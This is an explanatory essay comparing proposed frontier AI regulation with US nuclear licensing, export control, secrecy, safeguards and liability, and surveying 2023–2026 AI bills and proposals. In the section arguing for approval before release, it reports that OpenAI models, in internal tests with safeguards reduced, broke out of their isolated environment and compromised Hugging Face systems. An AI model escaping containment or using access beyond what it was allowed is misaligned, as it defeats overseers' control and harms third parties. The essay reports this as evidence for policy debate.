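# Should frontier AI be regulated like nuclear technology? The comparison, the slippery-slope objection and whether controls can be undone

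## What does it mean to regulate a technology like nuclear technology?

Under nuclear-style regulation of artificial intelligence, governments would license and inspect the most capable AI systems and restrict their export, much as they control reactors, uranium and weapons designs. Some politicians, researchers and AI companies support this because they expect such systems to endanger public safety on a large scale. Opponents reply that the two technologies are too different for the comparison to guide policy, or that controls, once introduced, will expand, be open to abuse and be impossible to remove.

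*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that "nuclear" means different things across them. Some refer to the safety rules for power stations, some to the effort to stop the spread of bombs, and some to the failed plans of the 1940s for international control of atomic energy. Saying that AI should be "regulated like nuclear" is therefore vague unless one specifies which rules. Most proposals borrow from one or more of five: reactor licensing, export control, secrecy, international inspection of nuclear material, and special liability law.

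### Frontier AI, weights and compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and, by extension, the companies that train them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about chemistry. A model at the frontier this year may not be there next year. Some writers also include danger in the definition. Hatz, for example, uses the term for highly capable models whose abilities could pose a severe risk to public safety. The choice of definition matters in drafting a law, because a rule for "the most capable models" would cover the leading model even if it were harmless, while a rule for "dangerous models" needs somebody to measure the danger first.

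A trained model is a file containing a long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training starts with roughly random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly until the model's outputs fit the examples in the training data. Anyone with a copy of the finished file and enough chips can run the model or train it further, for instance to make it stop refusing dangerous requests. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so customers can use the model without having the file. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These are called open-weight models, and their developers cannot recall the copies once people have downloaded them.

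Compute is the computing work needed to train or run a model, or the chips that do this work. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months in large data centres. Running it for a single user takes far less. Chips interest regulators because they are physical objects with makers, buyers and locations. In Hatz's account of the literature, Sastry and colleagues argue that chips offer a way to control AI that data and algorithms do not, since hardware is tangible and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Such a scarce input is usually called a chokepoint, because whoever controls it can control the whole technology. The classic nuclear chokepoint is enriched uranium.

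### Bombs and power stations

American nuclear law began as weapons law. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, soon after the wartime bomb programme, and created an Atomic Energy Commission whose first priority was weapons (Guerra and Khlaaf, *Fission for Algorithms*, 2025). Private companies entered nuclear power only after Congress revised the law in 1954. In 1975 a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), took over regulating power plants.

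Two regimes with different aims came out of this history. The power regime lets companies build reactors under conditions meant to keep the neighbours from harm. Officials expect companies to build them and mostly want them to. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* even lists "free competition in private enterprise" among the things that U.S. atomic policy should strengthen. The weapons regime aims to keep everyone outside the government from getting nuclear weapons at all. No company can apply for a licence to own an atomic bomb. The Act's definition of the equipment that licences cover includes the words "except an atomic weapon", and a separate chapter deals with weapons. Abroad, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967, and binds its other members not to acquire them.

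The two regimes are hard to keep apart because power stations and bombs use the same materials. Less than one per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between three and five per cent, and bombs around ninety, but the same kind of plant can produce both. Reactors also make plutonium as they run, which can be used in a bomb once it is separated from the spent fuel. Export controls and international inspection exist because of this overlap, and they govern civilian trade to keep weapons from spreading.

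The public has never distinguished military from civil nuclear technology very well either. Guerra and Khlaaf describe how fallout from weapons tests turned people against radiation from any source, and how the Atomic Energy Commission then had to win back trust in nuclear power stations.

People blur these regimes in the same way when they talk about AI. A politician who wants developers to prove a model safe before releasing it is borrowing from the regulation of nuclear power, while one who wants to keep model weights away from a rival state is borrowing from the control of nuclear weapons. Those who call for an international body with a monopoly on the most dangerous work are drawing on the Baruch Plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union rejected and which never took effect.

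### Licensing a reactor

The U.S. Code's *Atomic Energy Licenses* (2015) prohibits anyone in the United States from making, owning, using, importing or exporting a "utilization or production facility" without a licence from the Commission. A production facility makes "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. A utilization facility, in practice a reactor, uses it. Congress left the Commission to determine by rule which devices can make or use such material in quantities that matter for defence, or in ways that affect public health and safety.

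The Commission may grant a commercial licence only if the planned activity serves a useful purpose in proportion to the nuclear material it will consume. The applicant must also be equipped to follow the safety standards, agree to follow them, and agree to hand over technical information. A company under foreign control cannot have a licence, and neither can anyone whose activity would, in the Commission's opinion, be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. A licence lasts at most forty years from the start of operation, and the Commission can renew it. The regime has always had a lighter tier for medical and research reactors, on which Congress told the Commission to impose only the minimum regulation that its duties allow.

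The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* describes the traditional two-stage process, in which an electricity company needs a construction permit and then an operating licence. The company first files a Safety Analysis Report that describes the plant's design and site, analyses hypothetical accidents, and explains which features would prevent them or reduce their effects. It also submits an assessment of the environmental impact. NRC staff check that the application contains enough information to review and hold a public meeting near the site. They then assess the surrounding population, the local geology and earthquakes, the plant's expected behaviour in an accident, the company's technical qualifications and the emergency plans, and publish their conclusions in a Safety Evaluation Report. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent panel of experts,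 conducts its own review and reports to the commissioners. Next, a board of one lawyer and two technically qualified members holds a public hearing, which members of the public can petition to join as full parties. The company can get a construction permit only after these steps. To get an operating licence, it must then submit its final design and operating procedures.

Since 1989 companies have been able to apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant. The company must specify in advance the inspections, tests and analyses it will carry out and the results that will count as a pass. It may not start the plant until the NRC has verified that those results have been achieved. A manufacturer can also have a standard reactor design certified for fifteen years, independently of any site. During that time the NRC can change the design only if it failed the rules in force at certification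 or public safety requires a change, and buyers need not reargue the points settled at certification. In 2026 the NRC moved to speed up licensing. It proposed a 553-page overhaul of the process, as Patel reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026), and set schedules for contested hearings. The hearing rule leaves the standards for a licence unchanged, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

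The applicant carries the burden of proof throughout and must satisfy NRC staff that its plant would not be dangerous. The NRC's test is "reasonable assurance of adequate protection" of public health and safety, which is less than certainty. *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that an October 2026 rule lets companies rely on test data from demonstration reactors run by the Energy Department or the Department of War. They must still demonstrate that their own plant complies, and identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. Writers on AI have adopted the idea of putting the burden of proof on the developer under the name "affirmative safety". Hatz cites a proposal by Wasil and colleagues to make developers show that certain risks stay below fixed thresholds.

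After granting a licence, the NRC oversees construction and operation for the life of the plant and posts resident inspectors at operating sites. Every reactor licence requires its holder to notify the NRC immediately of any accident that could release more radioactive material than the normal limits allow, and the NRC can revoke the licence of an operator who fails to report one.

All this is workable mostly because of the nature of reactors. A large reactor is a building that stays in one place, costs billions and, by Guerra and Khlaaf's estimate, often takes ten to twenty years to develop. Nobody can run one in secret for long, and a review of several years fits within the schedule. Its design also stays fixed long enough for an inspector to compare the plant with the paperwork. And engineers know a good deal about how reactors fail. They design for "defence in depth", meaning several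 independent barriers between the fuel and the public, and they estimate the probability of core damage, of a radiation release, and of illness or death among the people exposed.

American regulators licensed reactors for about twenty years before anybody could put even a rough number on the risk, relying on engineering judgement and analysis of worst-case accidents. Guerra and Khlaaf date the first formal frameworks for nuclear risk analysis to 1969 and the first full study of accident probabilities to 1975, two decades after Congress began to require licences for private reactors. The 1975 study had serious gaps, such as overlooking earthquakes and ageing equipment, and the NRC moved away from it in 1979, although the method survived.

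### Permission to export

An American company that wants to sell a reactor abroad faces three layers of control. The United States must have a treaty-like agreement on nuclear trade with the buyer's country, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must license the export of the hardware and fuel, and the Energy Department must authorise the sharing of know-how.

The agreement takes its name from section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. Kerr and Nikitin, in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (2026), list the nine criteria that an agreement with a non-nuclear-weapon state must meet. The partner must accept international inspection of all its peaceful nuclear activities, promise not to use anything it receives for explosives or any other military purpose, keep the material physically secure, and get American consent before transferring, enriching or reprocessing it. If the partner explodes a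 nuclear device or breaks off inspection, the United States may demand everything back. The safeguards on what the partner received continue in perpetuity, and the American conditions also apply to material produced from it, such as plutonium that forms in an American reactor.

Congress then has 90 days of continuous session to review the text. An agreement that meets all nine criteria can enter into force unless Congress passes a law against it, but one that the President has exempted from any of the criteria needs a law in its favour. The United States has concluded more than twenty such agreements. Some in Washington would also require partners to give up enrichment and reprocessing altogether, a condition known as the "gold standard", which is not in the Act. This was under debate in 2026, when the government sought an agreement with Saudi Arabia. According to the Arms Control Association's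 *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal*, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, was not comfortable with the version that went to Congress.

An agreement allows trade, but the exporter still needs a licence from the NRC under Part 110 of its regulations. The NRC's *Export-Import* page lists what Part 110 covers: whole reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plants, parts "especially designed or prepared" for them, plutonium, uranium, heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite. Some items can be exported under a general licence, which anyone may use without applying. The NRC can withdraw general licences for particular countries, and it has suspended several for China, Russia and Pakistan. Other exports need a specific licence, for which the exporter must apply. If the application is for facilities or nuclear material, the State Department gathers the views of other departments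 and obtains assurances from the foreign government. If the NRC finds that an export fails the legal criteria, the President can still authorise it by executive order, after giving Congress 60 days to object.

Sharing nuclear knowledge also requires permission. Under Part 810 of the federal energy regulations, which the Department of Energy (DOE) explains on its *Part 810 Conference* page, Americans may help with foreign nuclear programmes only with the Energy Secretary's authorisation. The State Department must concur, and the Secretary must consult Defense, Commerce and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The rule covers documents, electronic files and expertise, even when they aren't secret, and it applies to help given to foreign atomic activities inside the United States as well as abroad. The Secretary has granted a general authorisation in advance for a list of trusted destinations.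 Help to any other destination needs case-by-case approval, as does help with enrichment, reprocessing, plutonium fuel or heavy water production, wherever it goes. The maximum civil fine for a violation was $112,131 in 2022, which is small by corporate standards.

Goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses, such as special steels and process-control systems, go to the Commerce Department instead.

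These controls would achieve little if a buyer could turn to another country. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal body of about four dozen governments formed after India's 1974 nuclear test, exists to prevent that. Its members keep two common lists. The "trigger list" covers nuclear material and equipment made specially for nuclear use, and members that export anything on it demand that the buyer accept international inspection. The second list covers dual-use goods. The Group has no treaty or court, and each government applies the lists through its own law. It works as far as it does because few countries can make the key equipment, and most of them would rather not see new nuclear powers. Unusual orders also stand out, because an enrichment plant needs thousands of precise parts that few other customers buy.

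### Secrets from birth

Controls on nuclear knowledge go back to the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress continued them in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. *Security Classification of Information*, a history of the subject, describes the controls Congress kept as comprehensive and rigid, and traces the category "Restricted Data", which is still in force, to that Act.

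Information ordinarily becomes a government secret when an official decides that it needs protection, but Restricted Data is secret from the start. The Atomic Energy Act defines it as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy, except data that officials have removed from the category. Lawyers therefore call it "born classified". On this reading, a physicist who works out a new bomb design at home, with no government job and no government documents, has produced a secret that she may not publish.

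Courts have hardly tested the doctrine. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had drawn largely on public sources. The government dropped the case when a newspaper printed similar material, and no higher court ruled on how far the law reaches.

Restricted Data can be declassified. The declassification section, as published on GovInfo, requires the Commission to review the data continuously and identify what it can release "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data mainly concern military uses of weapons, the Defense Department must agree, and the President settles disagreements. Most knowledge about power reactors was declassified long ago, and Part 810 exists partly because the government still wanted some control over it.

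Secrecy was feasible in 1946 because nearly everybody who knew how to build a bomb had learned it while working for a government at a guarded site. Secrets leaked anyway, and Ord's history of the period, which Hatz summarises, documents how Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security. An Energy Department booklet for people who handle classified nuclear documents, *Subject Area Indicators and Key Word List for Restricted Data*, gives the controls a modest purpose, to "slow" the spread of nuclear weapons. Secrecy has had time to be useful because a state that has the secrets still needs the uranium or plutonium.

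### Counting the material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has ties to the United Nations, monitors nuclear material. It uses the word "safeguards" for measures to detect whether a state is diverting that material to weapons. These measures have little to do with accidents, although the American Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards uses the word to refer to reactor safety. Each country, rather than the IAEA, licenses its own power stations.

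A non-nuclear-weapon state that has joined the NPT signs a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Kerr and Nikitin quote the model text, which gives the Agency the "right and obligation" to see that safeguards apply to all relevant material in all the state's peaceful nuclear activities, solely to verify that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such general duty.

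The method resembles an audit. The state measures its nuclear material, keeps accounts and reports them. Inspectors visit, count items, weigh them, take samples and compare. They also leave seals and cameras behind, so that they need not re-measure everything each time. For a plant that handles material in bulk, the central calculation is the material balance:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

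Suppose a plant begins the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, takes in 400 and ships 380. It should then hold 120. If the measured stock is 119, one kilogram is unaccounted for, and inspectors have to judge whether measurement error explains the gap. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount that could make one bomb. This accounting works well at a small plant but is harder at a very large one. If 8,000 kilograms pass through in a year and the measurement error is one per cent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten bombs' worth, and inspectors have to rely on the cameras and seals.

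Accounts also don't cover a plant that the state never declared. Many states have therefore accepted an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access. The United States uses its market to encourage other states to apply the Protocol. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the President must send Congress a proliferation assessment for a new cooperation agreement. If the other government does not apply the Protocol, the President generally cannot send the assessment until 90 days after reporting to four committees how the agreement would serve American security.

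Nuclear regulation relies largely on the physical properties of bomb material. A bomb needs kilograms of particular isotopes, which only large industrial plants can produce and whose radiation instruments can detect. Regulation also relies on states letting inspectors in, which they do because suppliers insist on it and because their neighbours have done the same. When a state refuses, the IAEA can report it to the UN Security Council but cannot itself force the state to comply. Several of the works in Hatz's review cite this weak enforcement as one of the lessons for AI.

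### A ceiling on liability

The last of the five instruments determines who pays for an accident. In the 1950s private companies hesitated to build reactors because one bad accident could have bankrupted them, and insurers had no record from which to set a price. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act. Congress wrote in the Act's findings that the government may pay part of the damages and limit what the responsible companies owe, in order "to protect the public and to encourage the development of the atomic energy industry".

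According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary *Atomic Energy Act (including the Price-Anderson Act)*, holders of certain licences must maintain a set level of financial protection against claims from the public, with more required for large power reactors. The first layer of protection is ordinary insurance. If claims from an accident exceed it, the operators of all the large reactors in the country pay into a common fund, whoever was at fault. Liability is capped at the total of these two layers, and Congress decides on any further compensation.

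Who can claim depends on how the federal Act defines public liability. The term includes the costs that states and towns incur in responding to an accident, or in a precautionary evacuation when a release threatens but has not happened. It excludes workers' compensation claims by employees at the site, damage to the plant itself, and claims arising from acts of war. Lawsuits count as arising under the Act, but courts decide them under the law of the state where the accident happened, except where that law conflicts with the Act.

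Such a scheme needs a small, known group of licensed operators whom the government can order to buy insurance and pay into the pool. It also needs accidents that can be traced to their source, as a release of radiation from a reactor usually can. Congress wanted a nuclear industry badly enough to carry part of the risk. In return for a cap on their losses, companies accepted compulsory insurance and, through the pool, a financial stake in the safety of their competitors' plants.

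### The proposed AI counterparts

Researchers, AI companies and some politicians have proposed an AI version of each instrument. Hatz's review covers several, including oversight bodies modeled on the NRC, chip controls, an "IAEA for AI" and liability rules for AI catastrophes.

| Nuclear instrument | Main legal basis | Proposed AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor licences and lifetime inspection | Atomic Energy Act; NRC regulations | Licences to train or release frontier models, with the developer proving safety |
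| Export control on equipment, material and know-how | Section 123 agreements; Parts 110 and 810; Nuclear Suppliers Group lists | Export controls on advanced chips and on model weights |
| Restricted Data | Atomic Energy Act | Classified research on frontier AI |
| Material accounts and IAEA inspection | NPT; safeguards agreements; Additional Protocols | Registers of advanced chips and inspection of data centres |
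| Capped liability with compulsory cover | Price-Anderson Act | Compulsory insurance for frontier developers, in some versions with a cap or a government backstop |

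## Who proposes to regulate frontier AI this way, and why?

The best-known early proposal came from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which would itself have needed a licence. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. A week later Altman and two colleagues wrote in a short essay, *Governance of superintelligence*, that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for the most powerful systems. Their agency would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely a developer could deploy a system. They wanted projects below the capability threshold left alone.

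The IAEA is an international inspectorate that audits nuclear material but does not issue licenses. OpenAI had used its name for a body with the powers of a national licensing authority, and later proposals often mix the two roles in the same way.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bills

The two senators who led that subcommittee, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework for legislation in September 2023. Under it, an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as face recognition. The senators also wanted to let people sue over harm from AI and to use export controls to keep advanced models and chips from China and Russia.

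Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025, is narrower. The Energy Department, which owns the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, would run a testing programme for models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Developers would have to join and hand over code, training data or weights on request, and anyone who released a model without taking part would owe at least $1 million a day. A model would not have to pass the tests to be released. The department would use what it learned to propose permanent rules to Congress, and would have to consider options as drastic as nationalisation. The programme would lapse after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

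OpenAI had become less supportive of licensing by then. In May 2025 Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI.

### What the companies ask for now

Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, moved in the other direction. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company long asked only for transparency, because rules written before anyone knew what the risks would look like could have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He now thinks the risks are here and wants binding rules for every model above a threshold of training compute. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could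 block or reverse a release, but only on those four grounds and with protection against political favouritism. Developers would also have to guard their model weights and report serious incidents promptly.

Amodei's model for this is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. He uses the nuclear comparison for a possible later stage, "perhaps relatively soon", when the strongest systems might resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes. He means bomb material rather than power stations, and he doesn't say in the main argument what stricter rules would then apply. He warns against getting ahead of the evidence. Anthropic has also named nuclear energy and financial regulation as models that may fit the highest levels of capability.

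Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and for a discussion of whether to ban the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI has moved partway back toward its earlier position. It published a blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, a day after the White House issued an executive order on advanced AI (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026). The company's sequel, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, asks for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before deployment. Its summary of what OpenAI wants mentions transparency, accountability and evaluation, but not licences.

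### The bills of December 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stricter state laws in place.

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing law. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced it in a 3 December press release carried by Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private verification organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the act would write into law what the Trump administration already does. Schiff gave his reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), arguing that Congress had let social media companies regulate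 themselves, with bad results, and should not repeat the mistake.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two House Democrats and one Republican, goes further on inspections by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. A Commerce Department office could limit how fast a company's models become more capable and could require human oversight of AI research. Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. Hashim and colleagues consider the 18-month delay the draft's biggest problem.

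Under the third proposal, the July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the government would license the independent organisations that assess developers, rather than the developers themselves. The text defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A revised version has no binding federal safety standards.

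Other politicians have proposed stricter or lighter rules than these. Senator Maria Cantwell wants mandatory standards and continuous independent testing, Stiffler (2026) reported in October in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*. Under a lighter proposal, described in Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*. This ban resembles the law on private atomic bombs more than the law on reactors, because nothing a developer could prove would make building superintelligence legal.

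### Hazard levels and resident examiners

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, an unsigned policy paper from November 2026, is the proposal that follows nuclear practice most closely. It has three parts.

The first is a public scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The Energy Department already sorts its nuclear facilities this way, by whether an accident could do significant harm beyond the site, across the site or only near the source. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has similar biosafety levels for laboratories. Under the plan, the standards agency NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would write the AI scale within six months. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and officials would check it against real incidents.

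Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, much as NRC inspectors work at nuclear plants and bank examiners at large banks. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would review safeguards while a model was still in development. They would deal only with national security, not with content moderation or business decisions.

The liability rules are much narrower than the rest, covering only AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions. The paper proposes no equivalent for models sold to the public. Contractors would have to disclose known risks, the limits of their testing and serious incidents. A company that knowingly hid a serious risk, recklessly ignored warning signs or misrepresented its system could face civil liability and penalties. The paper objects that legal protections designed for makers of conventional weapons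 can now shield AI companies even from the consequences of risks they should have foreseen.

The proposal also contains no licence. Examiners would "identify and address" risks, but the paper does not explicitly give anyone the power to refuse a release, so an examiner who found inadequate safeguards would depend on whatever enforcement Congress added later. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) has a similar plan, in which government examiners would check each developer against binding federal standards. Private verifiers would help only once there was a market of them that could resist capture by the companies they inspect.

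### An IAEA and a non-proliferation treaty for AI

National rules can't reach a developer in another country, so *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), written in September 2024 and put online in July 2025, proposes starting with national regulation and extending it internationally. Governments would first require notice of large training runs, then a risk assessment, and eventually approval before training starts. The developer would submit a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. Auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips, to catch unannounced runs. A regulator could later refuse to authorise deployment of a finished model.

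An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national regimes, promote research and share the benefits of AI. Enforcement would come from a Secure Chips Agreement, Belfield's counterpart to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country without a national regime certified by the Agency could not import the most advanced chips. The Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts nuclear exports in the same way. Belfield adds an optional fourth institution, a joint project of the United States and its allies that would take over frontier training.

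Belfield expects all this to take years or decades, and says the scheme assumes that frontier progress will continue to need enormous amounts of compute. Belfield concedes that the scheme would lose much of its point if better algorithms or distributed training made that untrue.

| Proposal | Who must comply | Main requirement | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Projects above a capability threshold | Licence | New federal agency |
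| Hawley and Blumenthal, 2025 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Take part in government testing before release | Energy Department |
| Amodei, 2026 | Developers of models above a compute threshold | Third-party tests on four risks; release can be blocked | Government agency or authorised private testers |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | Approval before release | New Commerce Department regulator |
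| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Developers of frontier models | Resident evaluators; tests before internal use | New Commerce Department regulator |
| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* | Companies developing the most advanced models | Safeguards by hazard level; resident examiners | Several federal agencies |
| Belfield | Developers above a compute threshold, and their governments | Approval of training and release; inspection in return for chips | National regulators and a new international agency |

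### The argument for approval before release

Behind most of these proposals is an argument that runs roughly as follows.

1. A frontier model could cause harm that is catastrophic and that nobody can undo.
2. Its developer would bear only a small part of the cost.
3. Competition punishes a developer that takes more care than its rivals.
4. So neither self-restraint nor penalties after the fact will produce enough care.
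5. Therefore developers should have to show that a model is acceptably safe before they release it.

The claim about harm rests partly on forecasts. Supporters usually begin with biological weapons and cyberattacks. Sexton (2026) argues for mandatory vetting in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. Sexton concedes that the catastrophic effects were still theoretical in August 2026, but says the capabilities were real, especially in cyberattack. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI and allied groups pointed to that summer's incidents with AI agents as proof of substantial catastrophic risk. Those incidents show that developers can lose control of their systems, but they are weaker evidence that AI could cause deaths on a large scale. Irreversibility is easier to establish, at least for open-weight models and for an engineered virus that is already spreading.

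The claim about cost is ordinary economics, since a company can lose no more than it is worth. Suppose a release by a company worth $100 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing $2 trillion of damage. The expected cost to society is $2 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million. A $500 million precaution that removed the risk would therefore benefit society but not the company's shareholders. Tsalidis (2026), in *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for state legislatures, argues that neither victims nor businesses that build on the model could absorb or insure such a loss. The Future of Life Institute (2026), the campaign group behind the bill, adds that developers use contracts to shift liability to smaller firms.

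Competition makes this worse even where managers are conscientious. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (2026), the management scholar Akhil Bhardwaj calls the largest AI companies hostages of one another, because if one pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. A company that delays a model for six months of tests loses customers, and the public gets a comparable model from another company anyway. A shared rule removes this penalty for caution, but only among the companies it binds, which is why Belfield also wants a treaty.

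Each of these premises alone would support something milder than licensing. If the only problem were that developers don't pay for the damage, legislators could make them pay. The Future of Life Institute's bill does this through strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness. Courts already apply that rule to blasting and to storing explosives. If the only problem were competition, common standards with fines would do. Prior approval becomes hard to avoid when the possible damage is irreversible and exceeds what any company could pay, because suing afterwards can't undo the harm or recover enough money. Congress faced a similar gap between possible damage and ability to pay when it wrote the Price-Anderson Act, and it kept the licensing requirement as well.

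The argument also depends on two assumptions missing from the numbered steps. Someone must be able to tell a dangerous model from a safe one beforehand, and the danger must begin at release. The second assumption is doubtful. OpenAI reports that during internal security tests, with safeguards deliberately reduced, its models broke out of their isolated environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A check at release would have come too late to prevent this. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use and the approval Belfield proposes before training address this problem, but they also require the regulator to judge a model earlier, with less evidence, and in Belfield's version before the model exists.

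The case for regulating AI this way is weakest on whether tests can tell dangerous models from safe ones. Requiring a reactor company to prove that its plant is safe is demanding but meaningful, because the company can calculate how the plant fails. One of the main objections to the nuclear comparison is that an AI company may be unable to meet the same requirement.

### What the nuclear industry knows about safety

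Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has worked on nuclear plants and co-wrote *Fission for Algorithms*, is more interested in the engineering behind a licence application than in the licence itself. She thinks AI companies mostly lack that engineering. In *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, a 2023 article in *Time*, she was sceptical of comparing AI to the bomb and argued that companies that invoke nuclear dangers should accept nuclear standards of proof.

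Her technical paper of the same year, *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, sets out what that would involve. Engineers first define a system's purpose and operating conditions, which they call its operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars. They then list the hazards within that domain, trace the failures that could cause each one, estimate how likely and how serious each is, and add safeguards until the remaining risk is acceptable. AI companies usually test instead whether a model can do some dangerous thing, such as help with a pathogen, which is little help in predicting how the whole system will fail in use.

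A general-purpose model has no fixed domain, so nobody can list all its hazards. Taken strictly, Khlaaf's standard would therefore require developers to specify each intended use of a model and show that the model is safe for it. Most current products would fail that standard. Her point doesn't depend on predicting a catastrophe, because a hospital that uses a model to sort patients has reason to want a hazard analysis even if no model ever helps anyone build a weapon.

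Bhardwaj thinks the nuclear companies managed to regulate themselves, and that AI companies could do the same before they lose their credibility in an accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities saw that another accident at any company's plant could close everyone's, so they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that year. Its teams, which include engineers from rival utilities, inspect and grade each plant, and the grades go privately to the chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums. Joseph Rees told the story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

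That is good evidence that competitors can police one another when they share a reputation, but weak evidence that they can do so without government backing, because the NRC had inspectors at the same plants throughout and could shut the plants down. Utilities also lose little by sharing what they know because they rarely compete for the same customers, whereas AI companies compete for nearly all of theirs. Bhardwaj himself thinks government regulation is still essential.

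### Weapons and the state

A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 produced a different kind of argument. Anthropic wanted to limit the military use of its models because it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The administration ended the relationship and designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that could have cut it off from its most important suppliers.

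Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, thought the company had misjudged its position. In the passage that Gruber (2026) reproduced, he starts from the premise that international law is a function of power. The United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea has nuclear weapons. If AI becomes as important as those weapons, as Amodei has long said it may, then a company that controls the best models is building a power base to rival the American military. Thompson grants that current models are nowhere near this. If they stay on that trajectory, though, he thinks either the company will leave the final decisions to Congress and the President, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive.

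The economics writer Noah Smith agrees, in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* (2026), and gives a more general reason. He argues that a state without a monopoly on force cannot enforce its laws or protect its people, which is why Americans may own guns but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. AI executives expect their systems to become at least as powerful as a nuclear bomb, so he concludes that no state, democratic or otherwise, will leave them under purely private control.

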